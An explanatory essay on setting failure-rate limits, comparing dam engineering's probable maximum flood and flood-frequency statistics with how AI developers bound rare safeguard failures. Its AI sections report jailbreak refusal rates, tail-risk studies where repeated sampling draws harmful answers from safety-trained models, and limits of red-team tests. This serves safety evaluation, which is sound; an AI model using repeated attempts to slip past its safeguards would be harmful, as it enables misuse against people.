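# Worst-case bounds or statistical extrapolation: how to set failure-rate limits for AI deployment, with lessons from dam safety

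## Why testing alone cannot show that a disaster is rare enough

Dam safety engineers try to keep dams from failing and flooding the people below. AI safety includes the similar task of keeping AI systems from causing serious harm or helping someone else cause it. The two fields have almost nothing in common technically, but both require decisions before the most important evidence is available. An engineer has to choose the size of a dam's floodwater outlet long before the flood that will strain it, and an AI developer has to decide whether to release a system before anyone has seen the misuse that would defeat its protections. Records and tests help with both decisions, but they can only establish failure probabilities well above the ones that matter. Simple arithmetic shows how large the gap is.

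### Spillways and overtopping

A spillway is a channel or opening that lets water past a dam without damage when a flood brings in more than the reservoir can store. To size it, engineers choose a flood to design for and calculate how the reservoir would rise as that flood came in and the spillway let water out. A large reservoir absorbs part of the peak, so its spillway's capacity can be much lower than the peak inflow, but a dam with little storage may need a spillway that can carry the whole peak.

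If a flood exceeds what the reservoir can store and the spillway can release, water runs over the top of the dam. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Flood Overtopping Failure of Dams and Levees* (2019), a guidance chapter for US federal engineers, describes what usually follows at an embankment dam, one built of earth or rockfill. The water moves fastest on the downstream slope and starts to scour the soil where it meets a tree, a bare patch or a change of gradient. The scour deepens into a small vertical step, or headcut, which erodes back towards the crest. Once it cuts through the upstream edge of the crest, the reservoir begins to pour out, the gap widens, and it is too late to save the dam.

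Gibson Dam, a concrete arch in Montana, survived twenty hours of overtopping in June 1964, with water up to 3.2 feet deep flowing over it. It had little damage because the rock on either side held. But in a 1985 count that the Bureau of Reclamation cites, overtopping caused 34% of all dam failures, more than any other cause. Under the guidance, analysts should begin by assuming that any overtopping of an embankment starts a breach.

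The best-known American case is South Fork Dam in Pennsylvania. The people who rebuilt it finished in 1881, leaving the crest two feet lower than before and a bridge with fish screens across the spillway inlet. The embankment had also settled about six inches at its tallest section. In the flood of May 31, 1889, debris caught on the screens and reduced the spillway's capacity, water flowed over the top, and the dam failed. More than 2,200 people died. According to the Association of State Dam Safety Officials, that was over one in five residents of Johnstown, the town downstream.

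### Safeguards and the decision to release

A large language model is an AI system that produces text in reply to a query. Its replies are partly random, so the same query can get a different answer each time. Some models can now provide enough information about breaking into computer networks, or about dangerous chemistry and biology, that their developers worry about catastrophic misuse, which means someone deliberately using the model to cause mass casualties or comparable damage. A safeguard is any measure that stops the model from helping with such misuse.

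Developers stack several safeguards. OpenAI describes three layers: training the model to refuse, running separate programs called classifiers that screen for misuse, and looking for abuse afterwards to disrupt it. Anthropic released its Claude Fable 5 model with safeguards that hand queries on some sensitive topics to a less capable model, and accepted that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. The company also expects attackers to try hard to bypass these safeguards, which is known as jailbreaking, because what they protect is worth money.

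A safeguard failure is a case in which the harmful help gets through. Like overtopping, it need not end in disaster, since somebody still has to act on the answer and succeed, but a prudent analyst doesn't count on a safe outcome in either case. Individual layers have failed in published tests. OpenAI's Astra model refused 91.5% of the requests in the company's own set of cyber jailbreak tests, against 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The refusal layer did not stop the other 8.5%, although the classifiers behind it may have stopped some of those. The tests also consist of deliberate attacks, so the percentage can't be used to estimate how often ordinary use goes wrong.

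The failures that worry developers most are far rarer than 8.5%, and tests are usually too small to reveal them. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that evaluation sets usually hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while models in use handle billions a day. ChatGPT alone received over 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. To observe a one-in-a-million failure, a developer would need millions of realistic attempts, and attempts in those numbers mostly come from real users after release. That is too late to inform the decision to release, and Jones and colleagues point out that for the gravest harms a single failure can be a catastrophe.

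Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) show in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* how much a short test can miss. They gave 313 harmful requests, with no jailbreak attached, to five openly available models that had been through safety training. When they took one answer per request, choosing the most probable token at each step, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When they drew 10,000 random answers per request, the share with at least one harmful answer rose to 74.0%. For Olmo-3-7B, the most cautious of the five on a single try, it rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. These are small models, and the requests include things like writing a phishing email, so the percentages don't carry over to the strongest systems or the worst harms. But the results show that a request that looks safe on one attempt often has a small chance of producing a harmful answer,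 which enough repeated attempts will reveal.

### Annual exceedance probability and return period

Hydrologists describe how rare a flood is by its annual exceedance probability (AEP), the chance that the largest flood in any one year will equal or exceed it. The return period, or recurrence interval, is one divided by the AEP. A flood with an AEP of 1% (0.01) therefore has a return period of 100 years, and one with an AEP of 0.01% has a return period of 10,000 years.

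The term "100-year flood" is unfortunate because it suggests that such floods come at regular intervals. According to the US Geological Survey (USGS), the chance of one is the same 1% every year, and USGS's *Floods* explains that two can come in successive years. The return period is only a long-run average. USGS's *100-Year Flood* shows that over 98 years of measurements on the Embarras River in Illinois, the gaps between floods larger than the 10-year flood ranged from 4 to 28 years and averaged about ten. For this reason, the agency prefers the term annual exceedance probability (AEP), which is the chance that a flood will exceed a given size in any one year.

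The size of the flood for a given AEP is an estimate. For the Big Piney River in Missouri, USGS puts the 1% AEP flood at 44,300 cubic feet per second, with a 90% confidence interval from 36,600 to 56,400.

AI has no agreed equivalent of the AEP. A failure rate may be per query, per attempt by an attacker or per year, and it means little without its unit. A system with a one-in-a-million chance of failure per year would be very safe, but one with the same chance per query would fail about a thousand times a day if it handled a billion queries daily.

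### The chance of at least one failure

Getting from a rate per trial to a risk over many trials takes one formula. Let p be the chance of failure in a single trial, whether the trial is a year or a query. The chance that the trial passes without failure is 1 − p. If the trials are independent and p stays the same, the chance that n of them all pass is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, or (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one failure is whatever remains:

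P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Over a 30-year mortgage, a house that a 100-year flood would reach has a 26% chance of being flooded at least once (1 − 0.99^30). For a dam whose spillway can just pass the 10,000-year flood, the chance of a larger flood over a century is about 1% (1 − 0.9999^100). If a hypothetical AI model's safeguards fail on average once in a million queries, the chance of at least one failure over a million queries is 63%.

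In that last case, the chance of at least one failure is about 63%. Many people would guess 100%, confusing this chance with the expected count, which is the average number of failures over many repetitions of the same run of trials. The expected count equals n times p, which here is exactly one. The runs average one failure each, but about 37% of them have none, another 37% have one, and 26% have two or more.

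| Case | Chance per trial | Trials | Expected count | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100-year flood | 1 in 100 | 30 years | 0.3 | 26% |
| 10,000-year flood | 1 in 10,000 | 100 years | 0.01 | 1% |
| Safeguard failure (illustrative) | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 million queries | 1 | 63% |
| Safeguard failure (illustrative) | 1 in 1,000,000 | 10 million queries | 10 | 99.995% |

In a footnote, Angell and colleagues treat an expected count as a probability. They consider a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output, and write that 1 − (1 − ε)^n is approximately nε, which equals 1 (ε is their symbol for p). Such a model would produce one harmful output a day on average, as they say, but the approximation holds only while nε is small. It is about 5% too high when nε is 0.1. When nε is 1, it gives a probability of 100%, but the actual chance of at least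 one harmful output that day is about 63%. Above 1, it gives values too large to be probabilities.

When damage adds up across events, the expected number of events is the natural measure. Dam engineers use a version of this. In one worked example, the Bureau of Reclamation multiplies a yearly failure probability of 0.000015 by an assumed 100 deaths to get 0.0015 expected deaths a year. When even one event would be intolerable, the probability of having at least one is a better measure.

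### What a clean test proves

All of this assumes that p is known. In practice, the developer has a test result instead, and for a serious harm they hope it shows no failures. We can work backwards through the same formula to see what we can infer about p from that result.

Suppose testers make n independent attempts and none succeeds. If the true failure rate is p, a result this clean had a probability of (1 − p)^n. Now look for the value of p at which that probability falls to 5%, the usual threshold for calling a result surprising:

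(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so the limiting value is p ≈ 3/n.

By what statisticians call the rule of three, after 1,000 tests without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3 in 1,000. If the true rate were any higher, at least 95% of sets of 1,000 tests would include a failure. This does not mean that the true rate is 95% likely to be below the limit, because that probability also depends on what one believed before testing.

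The rule comes from medicine, where a finding of "no serious side effects" raises the same question. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, a study of an inhaled painkiller, includes a planning calculation showing that even if none of 1,250 patients had liver trouble, the true rate could still be as high as 2.4 per 1,000. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the rule to red-teaming, in which people or programs try to make a model's safeguards fail. If a model gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts, the size of the widely used AdvBench set, its true rate of harmful answers could still be as high as 0.57%, or one in 174.

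Kaur rightly does not conclude that such tests are worthless. A model that failed 1% of the time would have only a 0.5% chance of getting through 520 prompts without a failure, so passing is strong evidence against a failure rate that high. But passing does little to distinguish between much lower rates. A model with a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would pass 94.9% of the time, and one with a rate of 1 in 100,000 would pass 99.5% of the time, even though the first fails ten times as often.

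Flood records have the same limit. If a river has stayed below a certain level for 98 years, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 3% on the yearly chance of exceeding that level, which corresponds to a return period of only about 33 years. Establishing a 10,000-year return period this way would take 30,000 years of measurements.

Suppose an AI developer expects N attempts at misuse after release and wants 95% confidence that the expected number of successes is no more than one. The developer must then show that the success rate is at most 1/N. Under the rule, that takes 3N clean tests, three times the number of attempts expected after release. With 1,000 clean tests and a million attempts to come (both numbers illustrative), the evidence is compatible with anything from no failures to about 3,000.

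For some software, developers can run enough tests to show that failures are rare. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) gives 4.61 million successful tests as enough to claim a failure rate of one in a million with 99% confidence, and suggests that many small embedded programs could easily undergo millions of tests. But such a failure-rate claim rests on assumptions, and the two most important are harder to satisfy for language models.

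The first is independence. Testers often write prompts as variations on a few templates, and a model that refuses one variant will probably refuse the others. Kaur calculates that with 25 prompts to a template and a modest correlation of 0.1 among them, a test is about as informative as one with 29% as many independent prompts. By that rough conversion, 1,000 prompts without a failure support a failure-rate limit nearer 1% than 0.3%. When an expert sends a hundred probes, each shaped by the reply to the last, the whole sequence counts as one trial.

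Second, the test must resemble deployment. A test with no failures puts an upper limit on the failure rate only for the kind of query tested. As Kaur points out, it sets no limit on the rate in deployment unless something links the two, because the failures may come from queries that the test barely covered and that real attackers send constantly. Running more tests of the same kind does not solve this problem.

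Dam engineers cannot wait 30,000 years, so they have used two methods. Some design to a worst-case bound, the largest flood they judge possible, without estimating its probability. Others use statistical extrapolation, fitting a curve to past floods and extending it to floods larger than any on record. AI developers can likewise assume that safeguards will fail and plan for the worst harm that could follow, or try to forecast rare failures from the pattern of more common ones.

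## The case for designing to the largest possible flood

Meteorologists first estimate the probable maximum precipitation (PMP), traditionally defined as the greatest depth of rain that is physically possible at a given place and time of year, over an area of a given size and within a given number of hours. Engineers then calculate the flood that this rain would produce, the probable maximum flood (PMF), which is taken as the largest flood the dam could face. They build a spillway large enough to pass it. The PMP and PMF are worst-case bounds, so neither traditionally comes with an annual exceedance probability.

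Myers (1967), in *Meteorological Estimation of Extreme Precipitation for Spillway Design Floods*, gave the US Weather Bureau's account of the method. The method's main purpose, Myers wrote, was to guide an engineer designing an earthfill dam that sits above a town and must never overtop. For that engineer, the probable maximum precipitation (PMP) is the rain whose flood has "virtually no risk of being exceeded", with "virtually" included because nothing in life is completely safe. Engineers had designed the spillways of most large American dams this way over the previous 25 years.

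### From "maximum possible" to "probable maximum"

Early American dam designers relied mainly on the largest flood on record for their own river. According to Myers, the less cautious designers believed that a few decades of records had shown the largest flood a stream could produce. Some earth dams from that period were overtopped and failed because their spillways were too small.

In March 1913, floods killed more than 600 people in Ohio, Indiana and other states and devastated the cities along Ohio's Miami River. The same year, the engineer W. E. Fuller presented what hydrologists now regard as the first flood-frequency formula to the American Society of Civil Engineers. In the discussion of Fuller's paper, A. E. Morgan, chief engineer of the Miami Conservancy District, proposed that in some cases engineers should instead work out the heaviest rain to expect and calculate the "maximum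 possible flood" from it.

In 1916 the District published a catalogue of extreme storms from around the United States and a procedure for moving them, on paper, to the Miami valley. These two elements are still the basis of PMP estimates, according to the US National Academies' 2024 review of the method, *Modernizing Probable Maximum Precipitation Estimation*.

Robert Horton, the leading hydrologist of the time, argued that there is an upper limit to the flood a stream can produce. In a passage that the National Academies reprint, he wrote that a small stream could no more produce a great Mississippi flood than a farmyard hen could lay an egg three feet across. The meteorologist C. S. Gilman made the argument more formally in a 1964 engineering handbook. He reasoned that some depths of rain are certainly beyond any storm, so there must be a lowest upper bound, which is the PMP. This argument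 does not establish where the limit lies, and hydrologists dispute whether observed storms show any sign of one.

Dam building accelerated in the 1930s, and in 1937 the Weather Bureau created a section to determine how much rain was possible. The section called its answer the "maximum possible precipitation", which the Bureau defined in 1947 as a depth that rain could reach but not exceed under known meteorological conditions. The Bureau conceded that the figure was an estimate because nobody fully understood what limits rainfall. In 1956 it adopted the name "probable maximum precipitation", and it later explained that it had not meant to change the values. "Probable" seemed more realistic, given the gaps in data and understanding. The word expresses doubt about the estimate, not a calculated probability.

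### Estimating the PMP

Weather Bureau meteorologists identified three physical limits on the rain over a catchment, the land that drains to a dam: the moisture in the incoming air, how fast wind can bring that air in, and the share of the moisture that can fall as rain. Wind was the main difficulty because nobody could adequately measure how air converges on a storm, so the meteorologists used the rain from real storms as a measure of how effective the winds had been.

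That is why the method starts with a catalogue of storms. The US Army Corps of Engineers took over the Miami collection, and by 1967 it had data on almost 700 storms. Many of the most extreme measurements come from bucket surveys, in which investigators visit the area after a storm and look for containers that caught the rain. The area near Smethport, Pennsylvania, had no standard gauges when a storm struck in July 1942, but surveyors obtained more than 400 measurements. One, from a mason jar, showed 780 mm of rain in four and a half hours.

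The next step is transposition, in which meteorologists move a storm to the dam's catchment if they judge that it fell elsewhere largely by chance. In the central United States they can move storms a long way, because similar storms occur over large areas and the terrain has little effect on them. Mountains make the decision harder. The Miami engineers left out a July 1916 storm in North Carolina that had dropped far more rain than any other in their catalogue, because they judged that such storms could not cross the mountains. The National Academies call this judgment reasonable but also treat it as an example of how subjective transposition is.

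Meteorologists then estimate how much rain the same storm would have produced in the moistest air available. They measure moisture as precipitable water, the depth of liquid that would form if all the vapor in a column of air condensed. They usually estimate it from the dew point, the temperature at which the air becomes saturated, and base the maximum on the highest dew points in 25 to 50 years of records. The temperature of the sea surface physically limits the dew point, because vapor condenses onto the water when the dew point is higher.

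Suppose a storm dropped 400 mm of rain in 24 hours from air that held 60 mm of precipitable water, in a place where the maximum is 78 mm. (All the numbers in this example are illustrative.) At maximum moisture, the storm would have produced:

400 × (78 ÷ 60) = 400 × 1.3 = 520 mm

The dam site is farther from the sea, and its maximum is only 70.2 mm. Moving the storm there reduces the rain:

520 × (70.2 ÷ 78) = 520 × 0.9 = 468 mm

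The 78 cancels out, so the whole adjustment is 70.2 ÷ 60, or 1.17. Any error in the figure for the storm's own moisture directly affects the result. If the air had held 66 mm of moisture, the same storm would give only 425 mm of rain at the dam.

This calculation increases the moisture but leaves the winds unchanged. It therefore assumes that at least one storm in the collection had winds close to the most effective possible in the region. Myers stated this assumption and concluded that the fewer storms meteorologists have to work with, the more factors they must maximize. In the western mountains, where they can't easily move storms from one place to another in their calculations, they also assume maximum winds. Myers acknowledged that some estimates had been too low because they relied on too few storms or on storms that were too weak. Meteorologists also try not to combine every extreme,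 because the resulting storm could not happen.

Finally, they repeat the calculation for each storm, for a range of durations and areas, and draw a smooth curve, called the envelope, over the highest results. If the storm in the example gives 468 mm in 24 hours but only 260 mm in its wettest six hours, and a second storm gives 455 mm and 300 mm, the envelope passes through 468 mm at 24 hours and 300 mm at six hours. Thunderstorms often set the limit for small areas and short durations, while larger weather systems set it for big catchments over several days.

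### From rain to flood

To turn the PMP into a PMF, engineers arrange the rain hour by hour in a plausible pattern and subtract what the ground will absorb or hold. They then use a model of the catchment to estimate how quickly the rest reaches the river, add the water already flowing there, and follow the flood into the reservoir. The National Academies' *Design Flood Estimates*, a chapter of a 1985 report on dam safety, explains that the last step relies on a simple balance in which inflow minus outflow over any interval equals the change in storage.

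To continue the example, suppose 468 mm is the average over a catchment of 500 square kilometers and the ground retains 68 mm. The other 400 mm amounts to 200 million cubic meters of water. If the reservoir can take 50 million before water reaches the crest, the spillway has to release the remaining 150 million. Over two days, that averages about 870 cubic meters a second, and the peak would be higher.

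The estimated probable maximum flood (PMF) also depends on how wet the ground is and how full the reservoir is when the storm arrives. The 1985 committee noted that some engineers choose the worst value for every such factor, which can make the PMF excessively improbable, while others choose average values. Experienced engineers can differ enough to affect whether they judge a dam safe.

### Short records and borrowed storms

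Defenders of the PMP argue that a river's own record is far too short to support an estimate of its 10,000-year flood. Myers gave the example of the Pecos River in Texas, which had a flood in 1954 that nobody could have predicted from the previous 53 years of measurements, although it is easy to understand given the storm that caused it. In 1942 a committee of the Boston Society of Civil Engineers studied the longest flood records in the country, some of which went back 100 years. It found that assigning return periods even to the extreme floods already observed was difficult and dubious, and that extrapolating to much rarer ones would be more so.

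Transposition uses storms recorded across a region to make up for the short record at any one site. An extreme storm may not hit a particular catchment for thousands of years, but one will probably hit somewhere in a region with many similar catchments much sooner. In 114 years of records at Washington, DC, the most rain in 24 hours was 7.13 inches. In August 1969, 27 inches fell in 12 hours near Tyro, Virginia, less than 125 miles away. The PMP for the Washington area is 32.5 inches in 12 hours over ten square miles, which is more than four times the city's 24-hour record but only 20% more than the rain at Tyro.

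Before the 1930s, engineers often borrowed floods from other rivers instead of storms. Rain is easier to transfer because it depends much less on the land below than a flood's peak flow, which depends heavily on the land the river drains. Engineers can also place a storm directly over a catchment that it only grazed.

Statisticians can pool data from a region too, but they usually rely on permanent gauges, which can easily miss a small, violent storm. Bucket surveys avoid that problem because investigators go to where the storm hit. But investigators chose which storms to survey, often because people had died or a railroad had been damaged, and they missed many storms in thinly populated areas. The catalogue is therefore poor evidence of how often such storms happen, though it is good evidence that they can.

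### A margin for the people downstream

The case for a large margin rests on what happens if the estimate is too low. An engineer can multiply the cost of a disaster by its yearly probability and choose the spillway with the lowest expected cost. The 1985 committee reported that a group of federal dam safety officials objected to this method. They argued that a yearly average may have little relevance to the owner and many others, because a failure may be a single catastrophic loss from which they never recover.

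A spillway that can already pass the largest possible flood also doesn't need replacing when a town grows up below it. Myers described small flood-control dams in forested areas where some risk had once seemed acceptable because hardly anyone lived below them. As more people moved in or came for the summer, engineers began designing more of these dams for something close to the PMP.

Machchhu II, an embankment dam with a masonry spillway in the Indian state of Gujarat, shows what can happen when a spillway is too small. In August 1979, extremely heavy monsoon rain fell on a catchment that earlier rain had almost saturated. On the afternoon of August 11, water overtopped the embankments on both sides of the spillway, and the dam failed. Estimates of the death toll range from 1,800 to 25,000, and the Bureau of Reclamation's *RCEM* (2015), a collection of flood case histories, uses 10,000. In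 one part of Morbi, the city downstream, residents remembered that a 1959 flood had reached only the first step of a temple. More than 100 people took refuge there, and one survived.

*Machhu Dam II (Gujarat, India, 1979)*, a case study from the Association of State Dam Safety Officials, puts the spillway's capacity at about 5,700 cubic meters a second, and the Bureau of Reclamation puts it at 5,400. Estimates of the peak inflow vary much more. The engineer Y. K. Murthy put it at about 13,000 in 1985, government estimates range from 17,800 to 26,500, and *Lessons Learned from Dam Failure* (Jain, Verma and Tiwari, 2023) gives 16,307. Even by Murthy's estimate, the lowest of these, the peak inflow was 2.3 times the spillway's capacity. Three of the 18 gates were not working properly, but that explains little of the shortfall, because the spillway was already releasing close to its full capacity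 with the others fully open.

Murthy concluded that the design had followed normal practice for its time, and the government maintained that nobody could have foreseen such a flood. Yet a worse storm was already on record. Dhar, Rakhecha and colleagues calculated in *The rainstorm which caused the Morvi dam disaster in August 1979* (1981) that the catchment received an average of 447 mm of rain over the three wettest days. In July 1927, a storm centered just outside the catchment had dropped an average of 782 mm on an area of the same size, also in three days. If the designers had moved that storm over the catchment, they would have planned for 75% more rain than fell in 1979, even without moisture scaling.

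Machchhu II is strong evidence for transposition, but weaker evidence that engineers must design to a maximum. Dhar and colleagues estimated that the heaviest one-day rain at individual stations in 1979 had return periods of only about 25 to 100 years, so a spillway sized statistically for a much rarer flood might also have saved the dam. The rebuilt dam has a spillway that can pass about 24,700 cubic meters a second, more than four times the original capacity.

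### A standard that is hard to bargain down

A larger spillway costs more, so a dam's owner has a reason to argue for a smaller design flood. If the standard is a return period, the owner can propose a shorter one or a different statistical curve. A rule that the dam must pass the probable maximum flood (PMF) prevents the owner from proposing a shorter return period, and official maps of probable maximum precipitation (PMP) make the estimate harder to dispute. By 1967 the Weather Bureau had published PMP maps for every part of the United States, and Myers listed consistency between projects as one of their advantages. By 1985 all the federal agencies agreed that large, high-hazard dams should be able to pass the PMF.

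Such a standard helps only if somebody enforces it. Annamayya Dam in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh failed in November 2021, when an inflow of about 9,061 cubic meters a second overtopped its embankment. Its designers had planned for a 200-year flood of 8,069 cubic meters a second, and model tests showed that the spillway could not pass even that. Jain and colleagues point out that the Indian standard required designing for a probable maximum flood of 23,296 cubic meters a second, more than two and a half times the flood that destroyed the dam.

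The PMP itself is also open to dispute. In several eastern US states, newer estimates are 20% to 60% below the last federal ones. The National Academies attribute this largely to tighter limits on where meteorologists may move a few crucial storms, especially the one at Smethport. The new limits may be sound meteorology, but they give anyone who wants a smaller spillway a technical question to contest, and the outcome can lower a supposedly fixed standard by half.

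### The 1994 verdict

Engineers and scientists knew about most of these weaknesses decades ago and still recommended the method. The 1985 committee accepted that PMP estimates change with new data, but found that engineers trusted them more than any other basis for sizing the spillways of new, large, high-hazard dams. It said that statistics from past floods could suggest a minimum capacity but were generally not a reliable basis for design where a failure would endanger people.

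In 1992 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees US nuclear plants, asked for another review because plants may also have to withstand extreme floods. A National Research Council committee reported in 1994 that it had found flaws in the storm catalogues, in transposition, in moisture scaling and in the treatment of mountains. It also questioned the idea of an upper limit, and complained that "PMP" meant both a physical maximum and whatever number the standard procedure produced. But it saw "no compelling argument for making immediate widespread changes", partly because there was no clearly better alternative.

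The committee was comparing the methods available in 1994, so its verdict is weaker than an endorsement. It also asked for better computer models of storms, more use of radar and a major research program on extreme rain. The National Academies have since called for a new definition of the PMP that does not assume an upper limit, but engineers still use the older approach. In *Design Flood Revisions & Spillway Adequacy in Steep Tropical Catchments*, Issac (2026) applied PMP-based flood estimates to dams in the Indian state of Kerala and found that many of the spillways were too small.

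Engineers cannot tell from the PMP how likely each of those dams is to fail. The 1985 committee thought the probability of rain exceeding the PMP was unknown and probably varied across the country. It supported the method but wanted engineers to be able to express design floods as annual probabilities, so that governments could decide where to spend limited money.

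## The case for return periods and flood statistics

Flood statisticians try to estimate the annual probability that a flood will exceed a given size, which the PMP does not provide. Someone then decides how rare an overtopping flood has to be. The 1985 National Academies committee, which supported the PMF for large American dams, noted that Britain's Institution of Civil Engineers called for estimates of the 10,000-year flood instead.

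### Drawing a frequency curve

Analysts usually start with the annual maximum series, a list of the largest flood or rainfall in each year, as Kottegoda (1980) does in the textbook chapter *Statistical Treatment of Floods*. An analyst sorts the list and estimates an annual exceedance probability (AEP) for each value. Under a common rule, the largest of n values gets 1/(n + 1), the second largest 2/(n + 1), and so on, so the largest flood in a 49-year record has an estimated return period of 50 years. The analyst plots the values against their AEPs, fits a distribution (a formula that gives the probability of exceeding any size), and reads off the flood with the chosen AEP. If that flood is rarer than any on record, the analyst must extend the fitted curve beyond the data.

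W. E. Fuller's 1913 formula was an early version of such a curve. Myers gives it as:

Q(T) = Q × (1 + 0.8 × log₁₀ T)

Here Q is the average of the yearly maximum floods on a river and Q(T) is the flood with a return period of T years. The 100-year flood is 2.6 times the average, and the 1,000-year flood is 3.4 times. Fuller had records from hundreds of streams and found that the factor of 0.8 varied too little between regions to matter, except in dry areas. Later statisticians have fitted more flexible curves.

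### The generalized extreme value distribution

Many formulas can fit 50 points about equally well and then diverge beyond them, so statisticians wanted a theoretical reason to choose one. They found it by treating a yearly maximum as the largest of many daily values. Suppose G(x) is the chance that any one day's rain is no more than x, and the days are independent. The chance that no day in the year exceeds x is then G(x) to the power 365. Mathematicians have proved that if the distribution of the rescaled maximum converges as the number of days grows, its limit belongs to a single family of curves, whatever the distribution for a single day. Similarly, averages of many independent values tend towards the bell curve.

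That family is the generalized extreme value (GEV) distribution. The US Army Corps of Engineers' coastal manual, *EM 1110-2-1100 (Part II)*, describes two of its members as "true extremal distributions" because they come from this theory. The chance that the yearly maximum is no more than x is:

F(x) = exp{ −[1 + ξ(x − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ) }

The location μ moves the whole curve up or down, and the scale σ sets how much the maxima vary from year to year. The shape ξ controls the tail, the part of the distribution that holds the rarest and largest values. (Some hydrologists write the shape with the opposite sign.)

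If the shape is negative, the curve has an upper limit at μ − σ/ξ. With a location of 100 mm, a scale of 30 mm and a shape of −0.1, yearly maximum rainfall could not exceed 400 mm. If the shape is zero, the formula becomes exp{−e^(−(x − μ)/σ)}, the Gumbel distribution. It has no upper limit, and each tenfold drop in the AEP adds about the same depth of rain. If the shape is positive, there is again no limit, and each tenfold drop adds more than the last. Unlike a designer using the traditional PMP, an analyst using the GEV therefore doesn't have to decide in advance whether a maximum exists.

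To find the rainfall with a given AEP, p, set F(x) equal to 1 − p and solve for x. When the shape is zero, the answer is:

x = μ − σ × ln(−ln(1 − p))

An illustrative station has a location parameter of 100 mm, a scale of 30 mm and a shape of zero. The 100-year rainfall has a 0.01 chance of being exceeded in any year, and its depth is 100 + 30 × 4.60, or about 238 mm. The 10,000-year rainfall has a 0.0001 chance, and its depth is 100 + 30 × 9.21, or about 376 mm. Rain that is 100 times rarer is only 58% deeper, although a small change in the shape would change the 10,000-year depth considerably.

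The proof behind this curve relies on assumptions that real rainfall doesn't fully meet. Wet days come in runs, and hurricanes and thunderstorms may follow quite different distributions. A year may also contain only a handful of serious storms, while the proof assumes an infinite number. The GEV is therefore a well-motivated approximation that analysts still have to check against data.

### Pooling stations

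Fifty years of data from one station provide little information about a 10,000-year storm. Statisticians therefore combine records from different stations, rescaling each by its own average and spread so that wet and dry places are comparable.

In 1961 the hydrologist David Hershfield assembled yearly maximum rainfalls from 2,645 stations, about 90% of them in the United States, for a total of some 95,000 station-years of data. For each station, he calculated how many standard deviations the record rainfall lay above the station's mean. The highest result was just under 15, so he proposed estimating the PMP as the mean plus 15 standard deviations. At a station with a mean of 80 mm and a standard deviation of 30 mm (illustrative numbers), that gives a PMP of 530 mm.

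Koutsoyiannis, in *A probabilistic view of Hershfield's method for estimating probable maximum precipitation* (1999), reanalyzed the same data. If 15 were close to a physical limit, the highest values should have bunched up as they approached it, but they rose faster and faster towards the rare end. A GEV distribution with a shape parameter of 0.13, which has no upper limit, fitted the pooled data well and gave Hershfield's "maximum" a return period of about 60,000 years. Salas, Anderson and colleagues, in *PMP and Climate Variability and Change* (2020), likewise interpret the PMP as a depth with a very small chance of being exceeded.

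Hershfield's pool is about three times the 30,000 years that the rule of three requires for a 10,000-year return period. If its station-years were independent, about nine or ten should have exceeded their station's 10,000-year rainfall, so an analyst could estimate that rainfall from recorded events.

However, one storm can drench several gauges at once, so 95,000 station-years provide less information than 95,000 independent years would. The method also assumes that stations share one distribution after rescaling. Koutsoyiannis accepts that this may not hold everywhere, and the National Academies describe the assumptions behind such pooling as strong. Analysts have nevertheless used the method to estimate very rare rainfall. The US government's rainfall atlas stops at the 1,000-year storm, but dam safety studies for Colorado and New Mexico estimate rainfall with an AEP of one in a million.

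### The Dutch sea defenses

The Netherlands was the first country to base a national protection standard on this kind of curve. Dutch engineers had long strengthened dikes largely from practical experience, without specifying a level of safety, according to TU Delft's *Optimization Example*. In 1939 P. J. Wemelsfelder, an engineer at the national water agency, published an analysis of storm tides at Hook of Holland, near Rotterdam. He counted how many high tides a year exceeded each height and plotted the counts on a logarithmic scale. The points lay close to a straight line, which he could extend to rarer tides. A government commission adopted his approach and recommended higher dikes, but the government did not act.

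On February 1, 1953, the sea at Hook of Holland rose 3.85 meters above the Dutch reference level, which is close to mean sea level. The flood killed about 1,800 people in the Netherlands. Kind (2014) puts its cost at roughly 10% of the country's gross domestic product.

Wemelsfelder calculated in *On the Use of Frequency Curves of Stormfloods* (1960) that such a tide was exceptional for a single year, but that a higher one had a 97% chance of occurring in any period of 1,000 years. Tides of 6 to 6.5 meters were physically possible, and he saw no good reason to assume that the sea would never exceed even those. Because there might be no natural limit, people had to choose one.

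Wemelsfelder's method divides that choice into two decisions: how long the defenses must last and how much risk to accept over that time. For small risks, dividing the accepted risk by the number of years gives the yearly rate, so a 1% risk over 200 years allows a yearly rate of 1 in 20,000. He thought the total risk should never exceed 10%, and that engineers should consider 1% or even 0.1% where thousands of lives were at stake.

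The Delta Commission, which the government set up after the flood, based its design levels on a yearly rate of 1 in 10,000. On Wemelsfelder's curve, that rate corresponds to a tide of 5 meters at Hook of Holland, 1.15 meters above the 1953 flood. Some thinly populated islands got a lower standard, between about 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 5,000.

The Commission also asked the mathematician David van Dantzig how high the dikes should be on economic grounds. As TU Delft's *Economic Optimization* explains, van Dantzig's method minimizes the cost of building plus the present value of the expected flood damage, where each year's expected damage is the probability of a flood multiplied by the loss it would cause. On Wemelsfelder's curve, every extra 70 cm makes it ten times less likely that the sea will exceed the design level. Suppose that 70 cm of dike costs €100 million, a flood would cost €20 billion,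 and future losses are discounted at 4% a year (all illustrative):

| Extra height | Yearly chance of a flood | Building cost | Present value of expected damage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000 | €0 | €500 million | €500 million |
| 70 cm | 1 in 10,000 | €100 million | €50 million | €150 million |
| 140 cm | 1 in 100,000 | €200 million | €5 million | €205 million |

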